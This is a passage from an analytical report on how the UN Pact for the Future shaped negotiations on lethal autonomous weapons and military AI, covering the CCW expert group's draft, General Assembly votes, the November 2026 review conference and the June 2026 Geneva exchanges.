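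Guterres cited the Pact there, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*, only to support his point that time for preventive action was running out. He presented the call for a binding instrument by 2026 as his own, and relied on his 2024 report for his claim that states broadly agree on human control. He was right to separate these points from the Pact, since neither appears in it. He was using the Pact to persuade delegates who had met under a different resolution.

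### The expert group's draft

The Geneva group, known in UN documents as the GGE on LAWS, met for ten days in 2025 and worked through a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had introduced the year before and kept revising. The *Rolling text* of 18 December (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks.

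Delegations had disputed nearly every word of that description, according to Bruun and colleagues. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to add "identify", so that only a system able to do all three things would count, because they worried that guided missiles might otherwise fall within the group's remit. Most other states, including the United Kingdom and New Zealand, replied that selecting a target already involves identifying it and that the extra word could narrow the scope too much. The December draft includes "identify". It also keeps "lethal", as China, Israel, Russia and the United States had insisted, but adds that a weapon still counts if it can be used without killing anyone.

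The draft has two tiers. The first would ban the use of systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and of any system whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The second calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the remaining systems. Under the draft, governments should, for example, limit the types of target and the area and length of an operation, make sure people can switch the weapon off in time, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission through machine learning.

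The draft's phrase about human judgement and control leaves a legal dispute unresolved. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that humanitarian law already requires such control, if only implicitly. The United States replied that control is a useful guide to obeying the law but not a legal requirement in itself. The draft says that control "is needed to ensure" lawful use, which is loose enough for both sides to accept. The whole text was provisional, because the group had agreed that no part was settled until all of it was.

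The Pact's influence is hard to find in this text. The draft refers to the group's own mandate but does not cite the Pact. It is also far more detailed than the Pact's clause and includes the principle of human control that governments had left out of Action 27. The Pact's promise of urgency did not speed the group up either. The group finished in September 2026, the last year of its mandate, though its members had hoped to finish by the end of 2025.

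### From elements to an instrument

In September 2025 Brazil read a statement on behalf of 42 CCW members saying they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the draft, though they did not specify whether it should be binding. In December the Assembly adopted another Austrian resolution, 80/57, which called on the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". That resolution does not cite the Pact either.

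The vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against, as did Israel, which had abstained in 2024. Bruun and colleagues attribute the change partly to the new US administration and partly to wider geopolitical tension. The wording also became weaker. In 2024 the Assembly noted Guterres's calls to "urgently conclude" treaty negotiations, but in the 2025 text, as published by the United Nations, it noted his calls to "commence" them.

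The expert group agreed on its final text on Saturday 5 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries accepted it and that it was not yet public. The CCW has 128 members and the group works by consensus, so the figure means only that no member blocked the text. Human Rights Watch complained that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made in the group, but judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

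The Stop Killer Robots campaign accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Lex International, a Geneva-based funder, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the main opponents of negotiations. Neither organisation is neutral, but the accusation is plausible because three of those four governments had voted against the Assembly's resolution nine months earlier.

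The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended after 4 a.m. on the 21st. According to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The members finally agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, in the words of the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, quoted in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding.

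Some governments had refused to accept "negotiate", and Thoeni said the conference settled on "elaborate" instead. That wording does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later. Supporters of a treaty gained more on timing than on legal force, because the members set a period of two years for the work.

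Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing" and said it lacked the urgency the technology required. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters that it "could have been much worse", which seems fair given that any member of the conference could have blocked the decision.

The decision closely matches the aim of the Pact's clause on autonomous weapons, which is to develop an instrument in Geneva without prejudging its nature. But most of that comes from the group's 2023 mandate, which also required it to report to this conference. The Pact may have made the step from elements of an instrument to a whole one easier to defend. However, the 42-state statement and resolution 80/57 are more likely causes, because they called for negotiations more recently and more directly.

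### The Assembly takes up military AI

The Assembly first considered military AI as a separate subject in late 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Smaller groups of states had already discussed it outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the conferences on responsible military AI in 2023 and 2024, then brought a resolution on the subject to the First Committee. UNIDIR links the resolution to three years of growing attention, prompted by initiatives outside the UN.

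The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations, only North Korea and Russia had opposed the draft in the First Committee. In the resolution, governments affirmed that international law applies at every stage in the life of a military AI system, from design to retirement. They also asked Guterres to collect views on the opportunities and dangers of military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons, and to summarise them in a report.

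The preamble of this resolution takes note of the Pact and repeats most of its clause on military AI. A later paragraph encourages governments to "continue assessing" the implications, using the same verb as the Pact. In UN language, to "take note" of a document implies neither approval nor disapproval. The Netherlands and South Korea had their own reasons to propose the resolution, but they also had good reason to support it with the Pact's wording. Most governments had let that wording pass three months earlier and could hardly call it unacceptable now.

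UNODA wrote to every government on 12 February 2025 and reproduced the replies that arrived by 11 April. Thirty-one states replied, compared with 73 for the 2024 report on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues suggest the difference arose because governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons, or more capacity to deal with them. That is probably right, but governments also had only two months to reply, down from nearly four in 2024.

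The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (A/80/78, 5 June 2025) shows fairly wide agreement among governments about the benefits and dangers. They expected AI to analyse intelligence faster, reduce human error and help monitor arms control agreements. They feared that it would leave commanders less time to decide, weaken human control over force and cause conflicts to escalate by accident.

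They agreed much less on what to do:

- Some governments preferred a legally binding framework, while others saw no need for new law at present.
- Several called for "norms, rules and principles", the phrase that had disappeared from the draft Pact in July 2024. Several others opposed the related idea of norms for responsible development and use, because it did not have consensus.
- Many stressed human control, but some thought that "meaningful human control" was poorly defined and could hamper legitimate research.
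- Some wanted the Geneva expert group to take on military AI. Others objected that its mandate was too specific and that not every state belongs to the CCW.
- Several proposed a new UN process, such as a working group open to all states, and at least one government thought this inappropriate for now.

In his conclusions, Guterres recommended that the Assembly take "concrete steps" towards a dedicated process on military AI, open to all. He also urged every nuclear-armed state to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He called resolution 79/239 and his own report "notable first steps" in bringing the discussion to the UN. He did not include the Pact among these steps, though it appears earlier in the report in a list of UN activities that several governments had mentioned.

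### Three days in Geneva

The Netherlands and South Korea returned to the First Committee that autumn with a second resolution. The Netherlands said in *UNGA 1C80*, a statement to the Committee, that the resolution "builds on the Secretary-General's report". The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States and Russia had also opposed a companion resolution in the First Committee. According to the United Nations, that resolution concerned the risks of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

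Guterres had recommended a dedicated process, but the Assembly agreed only to three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva, open to states, companies, academics and campaigners. It told UNODA to support the meeting and give the First Committee a written factual summary, according to UNODA's page for the event.

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. The agenda in UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) scheduled the office to introduce the resolution and the Secretary-General's report on the first morning, followed by a recorded message from Nakamitsu. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the exchanges the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States did not attend.

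The absence of the United States mattered because its military use of AI was one of the subjects. Experts described the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year, and software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Many participants warned that such tools speed up decisions so much that little time is left for informed human judgement, and that errors could then kill civilians or widen a war.

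The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative firmly opposed anything binding, and the participants broadly agreed only that more consultations would be useful. Song Si-Jin, the South Korean ambassador, proposed that governments spend the following months considering what the Assembly might do next. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a commentary from a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that the exchanges could lead to a permanent forum, but that this will be difficult because the great powers are reluctant to agree on norms.

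The exchanges took place because of resolution 80/58, which followed from the 2025 report, which in turn followed from resolution 79/239. The Pact's only part in that sequence was a citation in resolution 79/239. The exchanges could still be described as putting the Pact's promise into practice, since governments assessed risks and opportunities in consultation with outsiders.

### UNODA's own plans

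The Pact is more prominent in the office's planning documents. In the disarmament section of the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), UNODA undertakes to "actively support" governments in carrying out their disarmament obligations and commitments as outlined in the Pact. The Pact is also one of seven Assembly resolutions listed as mandates for the whole programme, alongside the final document of the Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament. Nakamitsu's staff can therefore cite it to justify working on a subject.

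The undertaking is very general, however, covering everything in the Pact on disarmament, including nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, which the plan describes as the office's primary concern. The more specific mandates are listed elsewhere, with resolution 79/62 under multilateral negotiations and resolution 79/239 under information and outreach, which suggests that the office did not yet expect governments to negotiate about military AI. The plan also assumes a political environment "supportive of disarmament efforts", which looked optimistic by December 2025, when the United States voted against both resolutions that continued this work.

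UNODA also runs training on responsible AI innovation and published a handbook on the subject in 2025. This work can spread good practice among people who build and use AI, but it does not bind governments.

### How much the Pact mattered

Most of these steps would probably have followed even if governments had never adopted the Pact. The expert group would have had the same mandate and reported to the same conference. Austria had sponsored its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and the two governments behind the military AI resolutions had also been working on the subject since that year.

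Governments treated the Pact as an authority, and Argentina's April 2025 reply to UNODA is some evidence of this. The reply is mostly about the defensive uses of AI and the danger of premature regulation, but at the end Argentina noted that it had formally dissociated itself from the Pact, which resolution 79/239 cites in its preamble. A government would have little reason to distance itself from such a reference unless it expected others to use it.

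The Pact was much less useful against governments that opposed new rules. Russia had dissociated itself from the Pact at the outset. The United States had allowed its adoption but later voted against both resolutions in 2025, missed the June exchanges and opposed binding rules in November. None of this clearly breaks the Pact, which does not require governments to attend any particular meeting on military AI and leaves them free to argue for a non-binding instrument.
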